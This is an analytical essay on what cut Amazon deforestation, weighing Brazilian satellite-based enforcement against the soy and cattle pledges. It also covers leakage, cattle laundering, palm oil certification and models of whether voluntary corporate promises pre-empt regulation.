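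Brazilian law already limited clearing in the Amazon, so the government did not have to begin by passing a ban. Landowners could clear no more than 20% of a property, and nobody could clear public land that the state had not assigned to a use. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) reports that officials estimated over 90% of clearing was illegal. As in Bolivia and Sabah, the problem was enforcement. Ibama, the federal environmental police, relied on informants and a telephone hotline to find illegal clearing, and its officers often arrived after the offenders had left.

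The federal action plan, known by its Portuguese initials PPCDAm, dates from March 2004, according to Greenpeace (2008). Its central tool was DETER, a satellite system built by INPE. A satellite photographed the whole Amazon every day, in pixels 250 metres wide. INPE compared images from two dates, marked any spot where forest had disappeared, and sent a map of these alerts every two weeks to Ibama, whose officers then visited the sites. Speed mattered because officers could impose the harshest penalties only if they caught people in the act. Offenders rarely paid their fines, but an officer who found a tractor on the site could seize or destroy it.

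The government also created new protected areas. Keles, Pfaff and Mascia (2023) list these areas, and better enforcement inside them, among the causes of the fall in deforestation. They add that reserves far from the pressure to clear land often save less forest in the short run than people expect, though such reserves may discourage road-building later.

Clearing rose again in late 2007, and the government responded with tougher measures. A decree of December 2007 allowed it to blacklist the municipalities with the most clearing. Landowners there faced more inspections, stricter licensing and reviews of their titles, and mayors faced embarrassment. A second decree, in July 2008, sped up the process for punishing offenders and made public the names of landowners under embargo. Another rule that year required borrowers to prove that they obeyed land and environmental law before they could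 get farm credit in the Amazon.

### What the companies promised

The Soy Moratorium began in 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign threatened soy buyers with boycotts and damage to their reputations. Traders agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2006, a cutoff later moved to July 2008 (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*). The signatories bought about 90% of the region's soy, so a farmer who broke the rule had few other customers. A single monitoring system checked individual properties for all the traders. The arrangement lasted almost 20 years, until most traders left in early 2026.

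Farmers could comply with the soy moratorium at little cost because they had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the cutoff. They more than tripled the Amazon's soy area while converting hardly any forest directly. In Baron and Diermeier's model, this is a case where the cost of conceding was low and the threatened harm was high.

The cattle agreements came in 2009. The four largest meatpackers promised Greenpeace they would stop buying cattle from newly cleared land, and state prosecutors reached separate settlements with individual slaughterhouses over illegal clearing.

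### What the dates can show

Annual clearing fell by 23,201 km² between 2004 and 2012, and 58% of that fall (13,486 km²) had happened by July 2006. The soy moratorium could hardly have caused any of this early fall, because the first harvest it could affect came in early 2007. That is true whether the moratorium began in May 2006, as UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon* says, or in July, as other accounts say. By July 2009, before the cattle agreements could do much, 88% of the fall had taken place.

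Measuring the decline in square kilometres makes whatever happened first look more effective, because there was more clearing to cut at the start. The percentage declines are more even. Clearing fell by 49% in the two years before the moratorium, by another 48% in the three years before the cattle agreements, and by 39% in the three years after them.

The government was not responsible for all of the early fall either. DETER was experimental until the middle of 2005, but the largest single drop in annual deforestation, of 8,758 km², came in the year that ended that July. More than half of that drop was in Mato Grosso. O Eco, a Brazilian environmental news site, cites figures showing that the soy price fell by 17% between 2004 and 2005, and reports that farmers could not afford to plant as much as before, which probably made them less likely to clear new land.

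Prices explain the later years less well. Soy prices rose steeply in 2007 and early 2008, but clearing rose by only 11%. An early draft of *(Deter)ring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, by Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, cites earlier work that adjusted for commodity prices and still estimated that conservation policies saved about 60,000 km² of forest.

Comparing dates can rule out a cause but can't establish one. A pledge made in 2006 may have kept clearing from rebounding in 2008, which the table would not show as a fall. To detect such an effect, researchers need to estimate how much clearing would have happened without the pledge.

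### Using clouds to measure enforcement

Ibama sends its officers to places where people are clearing forest, so municipalities with many fines tend to have a lot of clearing. A simple comparison of fines and clearing therefore makes enforcement look useless, with an estimated effect of almost exactly zero in the data Assunção and colleagues published.

Assunção and colleagues dealt with this problem by using cloud cover. DETER cannot detect clearing under clouds, so a municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer visits from officers in a cloudy year, however much forest its residents are clearing. If clearing goes up the next year, the missing visits are a likely cause. Nobody had records of where officers went, so they used the number of deforestation fines to measure visits, since officers almost always issue a fine when they find illegal clearing.

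The data cover 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. When average cloud cover rose by 10 percentage points, the number of fines fell by 5.6%. The published estimate is that a 50% increase in enforcement reduces clearing by 25% the following year.

Clouds also bring rain, which might itself affect how much people clear. The study adjusts for rainfall and temperature, and for the parts of each municipality that PRODES could not see. It also includes two useful checks. Next year's clouds do not predict this year's clearing, as they might if cloudy places were simply different. And in the years before DETER existed, clouds mostly made no difference to clearing the following year. (In one of those years, 2002, they had an effect in the opposite direction.)

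The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Given the standard error that Assunção and colleagues report, 50% more enforcement could cut deforestation by anywhere from about 2% to about 50%. The link between clouds and fines is also only just strong enough for this method, by the usual test. And the method cannot distinguish people deterred by the risk of punishment from people who stopped because Ibama had destroyed their equipment.

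Larger figures from the same research circulate widely. The early draft estimated that clearing from 2007 to 2011 was 57% lower than it would have been under the old policy and 73% lower than with no fines. A summary by the Climate Policy Initiative, where two of the researchers worked, gives 59% for the first comparison, and its numbers imply 75% for the second. A later version, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), estimated that halving enforcement would raise clearing by 44%. The published figure implies a rise of roughly 26% to 30%.

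The published paper still estimates that without DETER, and with fines at their old level, people would have cleared 279,000 km² from 2007 to 2016, instead of the 69,500 km² they did clear. That is 27,900 km² a year for ten years, slightly more than in 2004. If that estimate were right, the moratorium, the cattle agreements and lower prices would have done almost nothing to reduce clearing. But it extrapolates from the effect of modest changes in enforcement, caused by cloud cover, to a very large one, so the 25% figure is safer to quote.

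### Comparing the two sides of the border

Robin Burgess, Francisco Costa and Benjamin Olken compared forest on either side of Brazil's Amazon border. Land a few kilometres apart has much the same soil, weather and distance from world markets, but Brazilian law applies only on one side. In the early 2000s forest just inside Brazil was disappearing several times as fast as forest just outside it, until the gap closed around 2006.

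A fall in world soy or beef prices should have affected both sides of the border, so it cannot easily explain why only the Brazilian side improved. The comparison shows that something specific to Brazil changed, which could in principle include the soy moratorium, since that also stopped at the border. But much of the border runs through remote forest far from the main soy frontier, and the gap closed too early for the moratorium to have had much effect, so action by the Brazilian state is the better explanation. Because so much of the border is remote, the result may not apply to Mato Grosso, where most of the soy was.

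### Isolating the effect of the soy pledge

Robert Heilmayr and colleagues published the main estimate of the moratorium's effect in 2020. They had to separate that effect from the effect of federal policies that were tightening at the same time. According to UC Santa Barbara, Heilmayr's university, they did this using three features of the moratorium: it began in 2006, it mattered only for land where soy would grow, and it applied only in the Amazon rainforest. Federal policy covered a larger region that included part of the Cerrado, the savannah to the south and east.

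Some invented figures show how the comparison works.

| Land | Cleared per year before 2006 | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, good for soy | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Amazon, poor for soy | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Cerrado, good for soy | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.6 points |
| Cerrado, poor for soy | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3 points |

In the Amazon, the annual rate of clearing fell by 1.0 percentage point more on soy land than on other land. In the Cerrado, where the moratorium did not apply, the difference was 0.3 points, which must be due to lower soy prices or some other cause. That leaves 0.7 points for the moratorium. Without it, soy land in the Amazon would have lost 1.2% of its forest a year instead of 0.5%.

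Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the pledge reduced clearing in the soy-suitable parts of the Amazon by 35% from 2006 to 2016, saving about 18,000 km² of forest. Across the whole Amazon, 69,500 km² was cleared in roughly the same decade, so by that estimate the total would have been about a quarter higher without the pledge.

That is a large effect for a rule about one crop. In the year before the campaign, soy had spread into about 1,600 km² of recently cleared forest, equal to only about 8% of that year's clearing. Rausch, who also worked on the 2020 study, and her colleagues explain that much of the benefit came on land outside soy farms. Speculators clear forest partly because they hope to sell the land to a soy farmer, and the moratorium made such land harder to sell. WWF's Swiss branch funded the 2026 analysis, and its Brazilian branch has defended the moratorium in court, but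 the explanation fits the numbers.

The method would overstate the moratorium's effect if Ibama had concentrated its extra effort on soy land inside the rainforest. It would also overstate the effect if soy growers had moved their clearing to the Cerrado, because that would have increased clearing on the comparison land. Heilmayr and colleagues found little sign of such a move.

### Testing public and private measures together

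The studies so far each test one kind of policy. In *Deforestation-focused policies do not reduce degradation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2026), Cammelli, Gibbs and colleagues tested four in the same three states, Pará, Rondônia and Mato Grosso. For each policy, they compared municipalities before and after it took effect with municipalities it had not reached. They counted a private pledge as present where the companies that had signed it bought a large enough share of the local soy or cattle.

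The Soy Moratorium had the largest and most reliable effect on deforestation, though only in municipalities that grew soy. The blacklist also reduced clearing, mostly in its early years, but the effect appeared only in comparisons between municipalities that had started with similar amounts of forest. The meatpackers' promise to Greenpeace seemed to reduce clearing too, but not when the researchers compared municipalities in this way. The prosecutors' settlements with slaughterhouses reduced clearing only briefly.

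This is the closest we have to a direct comparison of the two routes, and the private pledge did better than the blacklist. But the blacklist was only one part of the federal plan. DETER still monitored municipalities that were not on the list, and Ibama could still inspect them, so the comparison measures only what the list added to existing enforcement. Nobody can test the whole plan this way, because it covered every municipality in the Brazilian Amazon.

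None of the four policies did much to reduce *degradation*, which is damage from fire, logging and drought that leaves some trees standing. Cammelli and colleagues cite estimates that 17% of the forest in the wider Amazon basin was degraded between 1995 and 2017, compared with 11% lost to deforestation. Less clearing left fewer forest edges exposed, which reduced the damage a little. Beyond that, the private pledges had no reliable benefit, and logging increased where the meatpackers' agreement applied, perhaps because people moved from ranching into timber.

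Cammelli and colleagues had expected the blacklist to do better, because it also brought more policing of illegal fires and logging, but it did better only during the severe drought of 2015 and 2016. A mayor could get a municipality off the list by reducing deforestation alone, and soy traders likewise checked farms only for clearing. Since the government changed its rule in 2023, a municipality with more than 80 km² of degradation in a year goes on the list regardless of its deforestation record. Cammelli and colleagues found no company in the Brazilian Amazon that had documented action aimed specifically at degradation.

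### Dividing the credit

Cammelli and colleagues also cite earlier estimates of what each policy achieved. Those estimates and the 35% that Heilmayr and colleagues found for soy-suitable land look as though one could add them up.

| Policy | What the estimate covers | Estimated cut in clearing |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the federal plan | The whole package of federal measures | 60–80% |
| Blacklist | Listed municipalities | 35% |
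| Soy Moratorium | Soy-suitable land in the Amazon, 2006–2016 | 35% |
| Soy Moratorium | Clearing for soy only | 57–66% |
| Meatpackers' agreement | Clearing for pasture only | 15% |

The lowest figures for each of the four policies add up to 145%, partly because each is a percentage of something different. For example, one is a 35% cut on soy land and another is a 15% cut in clearing for pasture. The periods and baselines also differ. Daniel Nepstad and colleagues, who reviewed the decline in *Science* in 2014, put it at 70% because they measured from the average of the ten years to 2005 rather than from the 2004 peak.

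Some of the estimates also count the same forest twice. The blacklist was part of the federal plan, and Assunção and colleagues found that it had no clear separate effect after accounting for fines, which suggests that it worked mainly because more officers were sent. The effects of separate policies can't simply be added either. If two policies each cut clearing by 35%, the second can only act on the 65% left by the first, so together they cut it by 58%, not 70%.

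Finally, the soy traders could enforce their private rules only because the state had paid for the satellites and land ownership registers they used to check farms. Those rules in turn made Ibama's job easier, because there was less reason to illegally clear land that nobody could use for soy. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the state and the traders jointly. Nepstad and colleagues attributed the decline to law enforcement, the soy and beef agreements, limits on credit, protected areas and weaker demand for new land, but did not say how much each contributed.

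By a rough estimate, the private pledges account for about a tenth of the fall in annual clearing. The moratorium saved about 1,800 km² a year on average, or 8% of the 23,201 km² fall. The meatpackers' agreement saved another 800 km², or 3%, if we generously assume that it cut total clearing in 2012 by 15%.

The two pledges account for more of the decline if it is measured proportionally, by counting how many times the rate of clearing halved. Between 2004 and 2012 it halved about 2.6 times. The moratorium reduced clearing across the Amazon by about a fifth, and with the same generous figure for cattle, the two pledges together reduced it by about a third. That is about 0.6 halvings, or roughly a fifth of the total decline. On the same scale, a federal plan that cut clearing by 60% to 80% would account for between half and nine tenths of the decline. The upper figure is probably too high,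 since a study of the whole plan can easily include some of the moratorium's effect.

The evidence therefore supports giving public policy more than half the credit and the private pledges between a tenth and a fifth. Lower prices and unmeasured causes make up the rest, and they probably mattered most in 2005. The rebound after 2012 also supports this division, since by 2020 clearing had doubled from its low point as federal protection weakened, even though the soy traders were still keeping their promise. Kuschnig (2023) concludes from such rebounds that the government's measures lacked resilience. The soy moratorium lasted, but it covered only one crop, and most cleared land in the Amazon is pasture.

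## Checking whether the harm moves elsewhere

The soy and cattle pledges bound only the companies that signed them, and only in the Amazon. A rancher who could no longer sell to one slaughterhouse might sell to another, or somebody else might clear forest to meet the same demand for beef. Campaigners who ignore this leakage will overestimate how much forest they have saved.

Clearing can move in four ways. In the invented example below, some meatpackers make a pledge, and the ranches that sell to them clear 1,000 km² less forest than they would have without it.

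| Where the clearing moves | How it happens | Extra clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Other buyers | Ranchers clear forest and sell to slaughterhouses that made no pledge | 250 km² |
| Other producers in the same supply chain | A ranch stops clearing but buys calves from one that clears | 150 km² |
| Other regions | Ranchers expand in a region that the pledge leaves out | 100 km² |
| Anywhere, through world prices | Less beef reaches the market, the price rises, and farmers abroad clear more | 50 km² |

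The extra clearing comes to 550 km², so the *leakage rate* is 55%. The general formula is

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − leakage rate)

which here gives 1,000 × (1 − 0.55), or 450 km². If the rate is above 100%, the pledge has increased clearing overall. The rate can also be negative, if people outside the pledge start to copy those inside it.

Leakage can also make the gross reduction look bigger than it is. Suppose two districts each lose 100 km² of forest a year. After a pledge in the first, clearing there falls to 80 km², but half of that 20 km² moves to the second, where clearing rises to 110 km². A researcher who compares the two districts will find a gap of 30 km², although the pledge has reduced total clearing by only 10 km².

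### How much of the cattle trade the pledge covered

Four companies made the 2009 promise to Greenpeace, which researchers call the G4 agreement. JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin (which JBS later bought) agreed to drop any Amazon supplier that raised cattle on land cleared after 2009, even if the clearing was legal, according to Global Trade Review's *Greater action on deforestation pledges needed to halt Amazon loss, study finds*.

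*Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved* (Levy, Cammelli and colleagues, 2023) measured how clearing varied with these companies' share of the local cattle market from 2010 to 2018. It estimated that the agreement reduced cattle-driven clearing by 15%, or 7,000 km², give or take 4,000, and that the reduction would have been 51%, or 24,000 km², give or take 13,000, if every company had adopted and carried out an effective pledge.

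The second figure assumes that companies with no brand to protect would have kept the promise properly. Both figures could also be too high if clearing moved from places where the four companies bought most of the cattle to places where they bought few, as in the example of the two districts. Even a 51% reduction leaves about half the clearing in place. Levy and colleagues attribute this to suppliers and parts of the market that nobody monitors. Anthropocene Magazine's *Do zero-deforestation pledges by the world's largest slaughterhouses work?* (2023) also notes that some people keep cattle mainly to occupy land. These people may not care much who buys the beef.

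The four companies had only 26% of the market in Pará, less than half their share in the other states studied, and Pará had the highest deforestation rates, according to a passage from the study quoted by the Re Soil Foundation (2023). Figures for the whole Amazon make the trade look easy to control through a few big companies, because the largest 2% of slaughterhouses handle 75% of the cattle, according to Barrozo. But ranchers sell to slaughterhouses nearby, and frontier regions with 10% of cattle production account for 40% of the emissions. A pledge could therefore cover most of the cattle and still miss many of the ranches that clear the most forest.

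Zero-deforestation commitments covered exports much better than beef sold in Brazil. They cover 82% of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon, according to a University of Cambridge announcement. The same announcement gives the G4 agreement's share of cattle exports as over 99%, without explaining the difference. But Brazilians eat about 70% of the country's beef, according to Global Canopy, and a large amount of the Amazon beef they eat is not covered. A campaign aimed at European supermarkets has little influence on a Brazilian butcher who buys from a small local slaughterhouse.

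Foreign buyers weren't all strict either. Brazil exported 64% more meat a year in the early 2020s than in 2009, even though deforestation had risen, according to *The beef supply chain continues to contribute to deforestation in the Amazon* by Imazon, a Brazilian research institute. Imazon concludes that most buyers tolerate the risk of deforestation.

### How cattle from cleared land reach a clean ranch

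A calf usually spends its first nine months on the ranch where it was born, according to a graphic by The Guardian (2025). It later goes to a fattening farm, which sells it to the slaughterhouse. Breeding is the riskiest part of the business, and the ranchers who do it often have worse environmental records.

The meatpackers' checks changed which ranches they bought from. *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero‐Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* (2016) examined daily purchases in Pará and found that slaughterhouses began avoiding ranches with deforestation after they signed the agreements. But they checked only the ranch that sold to them directly, so a rancher they turned away could sell the same animals to a neighbour with a clean record.

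In the 2009 agreement, the companies promised to start monitoring their indirect suppliers, the ranches that sell to other ranches, within two years, according to Greenpeace. In 2020, JBS and Marfrig were still announcing plans to do so by 2025. Prosecutors who examined animal transfer documents could verify compliance for only 38% of slaughterhouses' indirect suppliers, the Associated Press reports. Some of the other 62% may have been obeying the rules without being able to prove it. A researcher at Imazon told the Associated Press that some slaughterhouses have as many as six indirect suppliers for each direct one.

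*Cattle laundering* means hiding where cattle came from by moving them through a clean ranch, or by only naming that ranch on the transport permit. Mongabay's *Brazilian Amazon cattle laundering taints JBS, Frigol supply chains* (2024) describes an EIA investigation of cattle raised inside Apyterewa, an Indigenous territory in Pará. Ranchers moved the animals out without the required permits, and farmers outside then declared that they had raised them. One farm near the territory shipped 2,730 more cattle than it received between January 2020 and March 2023. The gap alone doesn't prove laundering, because a farm that breeds its own calves also ships more than it receives, but EIA relied on other evidence as well.

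Repórter Brasil (2021) wrote that prosecutors admitted their checks on slaughterhouses could not detect deforestation by indirect suppliers or cattle laundering, and that Brazilian companies had no established practice of tracking animals from birth. Without such tracking, a meatpacker can truthfully report that all its direct suppliers comply while buying cattle born on newly cleared land.

### Why the cattle and soy studies disagree

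*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) studied the land around slaughterhouses in Mato Grosso and Pará. Slaughterhouses came under the agreements at different times, some because a signatory bought them, so the study could compare places the agreements had reached with places they had not. It found no average effect on forest cover around the signatories' slaughterhouses by the end of 2014. The slaughterhouses in Pará had changed which ranches they bought from, so it is more likely that clearing moved to other ranches nearby, as the study's title suggests, than that ranchers simply ignored the agreements.

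*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used a model of world trade and land use to estimate the effect of the Soy Moratorium between 2011 and 2016. Before leakage, the moratorium saved an estimated 4,090 km² of Amazon forest. Of the clearing it prevented, 1,040 km² moved to parts of the Amazon where the companies in the moratorium bought too little soy to control what farmers did. Another 670 km² moved to the Cerrado, 440 km² to the rest of Brazil and about 130 km² abroad. The net saving was 1,800 km², so the leakage rate was about 56%.

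That much leakage should lower the credit the moratorium gets. If Heilmayr's estimate of about 1,800 km² a year is a gross figure and the model's leakage rate is right, the net saving was closer to 800 km² a year. But his study found little sign of a move to the Cerrado, so the two studies are hard to reconcile.

The cattle result is still worse, probably for several reasons. Soy farmers who broke the moratorium had few other buyers, while ranchers in Pará had plenty. Soy also grows in a fixed field that satellites can photograph, but cattle can be moved to a cleaner farm before slaughter.

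The two studies also used different methods. Villoria and colleagues assumed that forest clearing for farming stopped in every municipality where companies with pledges bought at least 75% of the exported soy, then used a model to estimate how markets would respond. Because the model assumed full compliance, it could not detect cheating. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs measured what happened to real forest, so cheating and weak monitoring worsen the cattle agreements' results in their study. A model of the cattle trade that assumed full compliance would probably have given a more favorable result.

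But Alix-Garcia and Gibbs looked only around slaughterhouses, so they could have missed clearing that moved further away. A working paper by Moffette and Gibbs found that the cattle agreements pushed cattle into areas where soy had previously expanded, and that the competition for land increased deforestation. The G4 agreement also left out the Cerrado. Mato Grosso has large areas of both Cerrado and Amazon, and Global Witness found that suppliers of JBS, Marfrig and Minerva there were linked to five times more deforestation in the Cerrado than in the Amazon, Sumaúma reports. This shows how much deforestation the agreement didn't cover, but not how much clearing it moved to the Cerrado.

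Alix-Garcia and Gibbs's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Levy and colleagues, who studied the same trade and did find an effect. Levy and colleagues had four more years of data, added the state of Rondônia and looked at the G4 agreement on its own. The prosecutors' settlements with slaughterhouses seem to have worked less well, so a study that includes them would find a smaller average effect. The 15% may also include some clearing that moved elsewhere rather than stopped, so it is best treated as an optimistic estimate of the forest saved.

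Little of the soy leakage went abroad, because Brazil's main competitor in the Chinese market is the United States, where farmers could grow more soy on land they already farmed. Bolivia and Paraguay, which have forest to clear, sold mainly to Europe. Villoria and colleagues warn that prairies and wetlands in the United States may still have suffered, and that other crops could behave differently. Oil palm, for example, grows mostly in climates that also support tropical forest, so if one country produces less of it, another is likely to clear forest to produce more.

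### Certified palm oil in Indonesia

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) runs the main palm oil label, which covers plantations and mills. A study led by Kimberly Carlson and Robert Heilmayr found that certification reduced the deforestation rate on certified Indonesian plantations by about a third. But companies had first certified old plantations with little forest left, so less than 1% of the forest remaining on Indonesia's oil palm plantations benefited, according to UC Santa Barbara.

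The same two researchers then checked whether certification moves deforestation elsewhere. In *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020) studied Kalimantan. The law there divides land into a state forest zone, where growing oil palm is mostly illegal, and land for other uses. They tested whether forest outside certified plantations fared differently when more of the nearby mills or more of the owner's other plantations were certified.

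Certification seems to have moved clearing from the state forest zone to land outside it. By 2016 its indirect effects had prevented about 49 km² of clearing inside the zone and caused about 46 km² outside it. The researchers suspect that certified mills asked small farmers to prove that their fruit came from legal land, so they cleared where it was legal. This helped the government enforce its zoning, but these indirect effects saved little forest overall.

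There was no sign that companies had shifted clearing to their own uncertified plantations. Where those plantations overlapped with the state forest zone, clearing fell as a company certified more of its land, which is a beneficial spillover.

Certification saved little forest in any case. Certified plantations kept about 28 km² of forest that they would otherwise have lost. Over the same period, oil palm plantations in Kalimantan, certified or not, lost 14,432 km². Even the highest estimate of what certification saved, directly and indirectly, was less than 2% of that loss. Stopping leakage will not make a scheme much more useful if most of the forest is outside it from the beginning.

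Newer pledges by palm oil companies cover far more land, but they may not have reduced clearing even there, in which case they displaced no clearing to other land. In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) compared plantations supplying mills whose owners had made a pledge with plantations supplying mills whose owners had not. Between 2001–2012 and 2018–2020, annual clearing fell by 6.63 percentage points in the first group and 6.50 points in the second. The companies with pledges kept them, but clearing fell about as much without pledges, probably because palm oil was cheap and little forest was left to clear. Growers without a pledge may also have cleared less to avoid losing future customers. If so, the comparison hides a real benefit of the pledges, though Stigler and colleagues found no good evidence of one.

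### Whether laws leak less

A national law binds small slaughterhouses as well as JBS. If the state enforces it, ranchers cannot avoid it by selling to another buyer in the country, and it can apply to forest whatever the land is wanted for. Rachael Garrett, who worked on both the cattle and the soy research, told the University of Cambridge that state policies "have better potential to cover different crops, land users, and regions". According to research summarised by TABLE, more than half of the forest suitable for soy is outside soy pledges, partly because smaller and less visible traders have not made any.

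However, law enforcement can miss laundered cattle, just as companies with pledges can. The cattle from Apyterewa were illegal before any meatpacker refused them, and they still reached the market. To catch laundering, officials need the same records of animals' movements that the companies lacked.

A national law also applies only within the country's borders. For Brazilian soy this may not matter much, since only about 3% of the clearing that the moratorium prevented moved abroad in Villoria and colleagues' model. That rate hardly changed when they extended the restrictions from 10% of Brazil's forests to 15%. They did not model a law covering all of Brazil's forests, which would raise prices more. A palm oil law in a single country would probably push more clearing abroad, because that country's competitors are other tropical countries.

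Countries that buy the goods can also make rules, as the European Union has done for several products linked to deforestation. An import rule binds every company that sells into the market, but exporters can send goods that break it to other countries. Between 2011 and 2017, the EU's share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18% to 9%, while China's rose from 68% to 82%. Beef producers have even more choice, since most Brazilian beef is sold within Brazil.

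An import rule could still achieve a lot if companies applied it to everything they bought. Villoria and colleagues modelled adding such a rule to the moratorium for all companies exporting Brazilian soy to the EU. The net saving rose from 1,800 to 3,980 km², because those companies also bought much of the soy that went elsewhere. Adding the companies that export to China raised it only to 4,170 km², since most of them were already covered.

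All of this depends on companies not splitting their supply. A trader could obey the European rule by sending soy from old farmland to Rotterdam and soy from new clearings to Shanghai, which would save very little forest. Villoria and colleagues assumed that keeping the two apart would cost too much. Stigler and colleagues' data on the palm oil trade give some support to that assumption. The average refining company bought from 138 mills a year and had only a 47% chance of still buying from a given mill the next year. Separating clean oil from the rest would mean reorganising much of the trade, but a company might do that if it would otherwise lose the European market.

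### Signs to watch for

The most useful number is the share of the local market held by buyers outside the pledge. Companies that pledged can have a large share of the national market or of exports while most cattle on the frontier go to companies that made no pledge. Nobody knows exactly how large the pledged share has to be, so Villoria and colleagues tested several thresholds. In the cattle study, clearing fell in areas where the four companies had more than half the market, according to Global Trade Review. If their share of a district falls below half, campaigners should ask who is buying instead.

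The harm often moves to a company without a brand. A new slaughterhouse near the frontier, or an old one that grows quickly after its rivals sign a pledge, may be taking the cattle that the signatories refuse. Bad publicity won't hurt such a company much, but its lender may care more. Brazil's state development bank, BNDES, has had a rule since 2016 requiring full traceability of cattle, but Imazon reports that the bank has not followed it. Campaigners could press the bank to apply the rule.

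A split supply line is easier to spot, because companies often advertise the clean part. A trader that offers "deforestation-free" soy to some customers should have to say what it sells to the others. Rausch and colleagues expect more supply lines to be split now that most traders have left the moratorium. They recommend judging the whole property, so that a farmer who clears new land can't still sell the harvest from old fields to a buyer that objects to deforestation. Campaigners should get that rule written into the pledge and, for cattle, the right to see where the company's suppliers buy their calves.

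## Judging whether promises weaken the demand for law

A campaign might do harm by winning a promise that stops a government from passing a stricter law, even if companies keep the promise fully and there is no leakage. Some companies make promises to prevent such laws. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American home appliance makers' association, thought "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

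### Why a modest promise can be enough

People who want a law have to spend money learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies can exploit these costs by offering just enough that winning the rest of what the law would deliver isn't worth a political fight.

In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Put simply, citizens stay out when

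value of the promise ≥ value of the law − cost of winning the law

Suppose a law on factory emissions would be worth $10 million to the people living nearby, and they would be certain to win it if they paid to organise and lobby.

| Cost of winning the law | Smallest promise that keeps residents out of politics |
|---|---|
| $1m | Worth $9m to them |
| $4m | Worth $6m |
| $8m | Worth $2m |
| $10m or more | None needed |

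In the top row the promise has to be almost as good as the law, so the companies may prefer to fight. In the bottom row the residents were never a threat. Promises that prevent laws are therefore most likely between these extremes, and they get weaker as organising gets harder.

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that under certain conditions these promises leave nobody worse off than a political fight would. In the second row, the residents end up with $6 million either way, and the companies avoid the stricter rule and the cost of lobbying against it. But the model assumes that the promise is binding, for example because a company has built the cleaner process into its factory. A retailer's buying policy isn't binding in that way. If the retailer drops it after the residents' group has disbanded, the residents have to pay to organise again.

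Each company would also like its competitors to make the promise while it shares the benefit of avoiding a law. The model therefore predicts more of these promises when companies can coordinate, as they often do through trade associations.

In a 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation makes companies cut pollution. They studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals across the American states from 1987 to 1992, when the total fell by 40%. A new law had made factories report their releases, and the figures, first made public in 1989, made it easier to find out who was polluting. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two large environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

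Pollution might affect how many people join such groups, so the researchers used the membership predicted by each state's education levels, voting and other characteristics. This only works if those characteristics don't affect pollution in other ways, and well-educated states may have cleaner factories regardless of membership.

The test also suggests only that a threat of law makes companies clean up. It doesn't test the other half of the theory, that cleaning up prevents the law. Maxwell and colleagues describe the 17 chemicals as unregulated, but Congress had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency in 1990 to regulate a long list of toxic air pollutants, including most of the 17. Some companies may have been preparing for a law rather than trying to avoid one.

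### Who gains when a regulator is watching

The residents in that model can lobby but can't boycott. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) put a company, an activist group and a regulator in the same model and found that who benefits from voluntary promises depends on whether the regulator is active.

With no regulator, the group can only put pressure on the company through a boycott, which costs both sides money for as long as it lasts. Each hopes the other will give up first. The company may concede during a boycott to end it, or beforehand to avoid one. If the company couldn't make a believable promise, a boycott would achieve nothing, so the group would have no reason to start one. The company's ability to make such promises therefore helps the group and hurts the company.

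In another case, a regulator rather than the group wants the company to change. If the company could not make a believable promise, the regulator would impose a rule at once. If it can, the regulator has a reason to wait, because rules cost money to run and it would rather the company changed voluntarily. But the company will change only if it thinks a rule is coming. If the regulator were certain to wait, the company would do nothing, and the regulator would then stop waiting. The only stable outcome is that each acts at an unpredictable time.

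The 2015 draft gives formulas for how often each acts. Let c be the company's yearly cost of changing voluntarily and k the extra yearly cost if a law forces it to. The regulator values the change at s a year, less q a year if it has to run a law. With a discount rate of r,

rate at which the company changes voluntarily = r × (s − q) / q

rate at which the regulator imposes a law = r × c / k

An invented company would pay $4 million a year to change voluntarily, or $6 million a year under a law, which would add inspections and paperwork. The regulator values the change at $10 million a year and would spend $2 million a year running the law. With a discount rate of 5%, the company changes at a rate of 20% a year and the regulator acts at 10% a year. One of them moves after 3.3 years on average, and there is a one in three chance that the regulator moves first.

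Had a promise not been possible, the law would have come immediately. The option of a promise lowers the company's expected cost from $6 million a year to the equivalent of $4 million. The regulator does equally well either way, because its savings on running the law exactly offset its loss from the delay. The activists lose about 14% of the immediate law's value to them solely because they have to wait.

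| | If companies can't make believable promises | If they can | Who gains from promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active regulator | Nothing changes | Companies concede to end or avoid boycotts | Activists gain, companies lose |
| Active regulator | Law at once | A promise or a law, after a delay | Companies gain, activists lose |

The activists' real losses could be much larger than 14%, because the model assumes that a promise does them as much good as a law. Home Depot's promise to avoid undefined "endangered areas" was not as good as a law against selling old growth.

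When all three are present, the company worries mainly about the regulator, so it concedes at the same rate whether or not there is a boycott. The group still boycotts because a law is more likely during a boycott. The long boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula fits this pattern. Egorov and Harstad write that several years of boycotts produced no credible voluntary change but led governments to act, and in 2003 India effectively banned the company's promotions of breast-milk substitutes.

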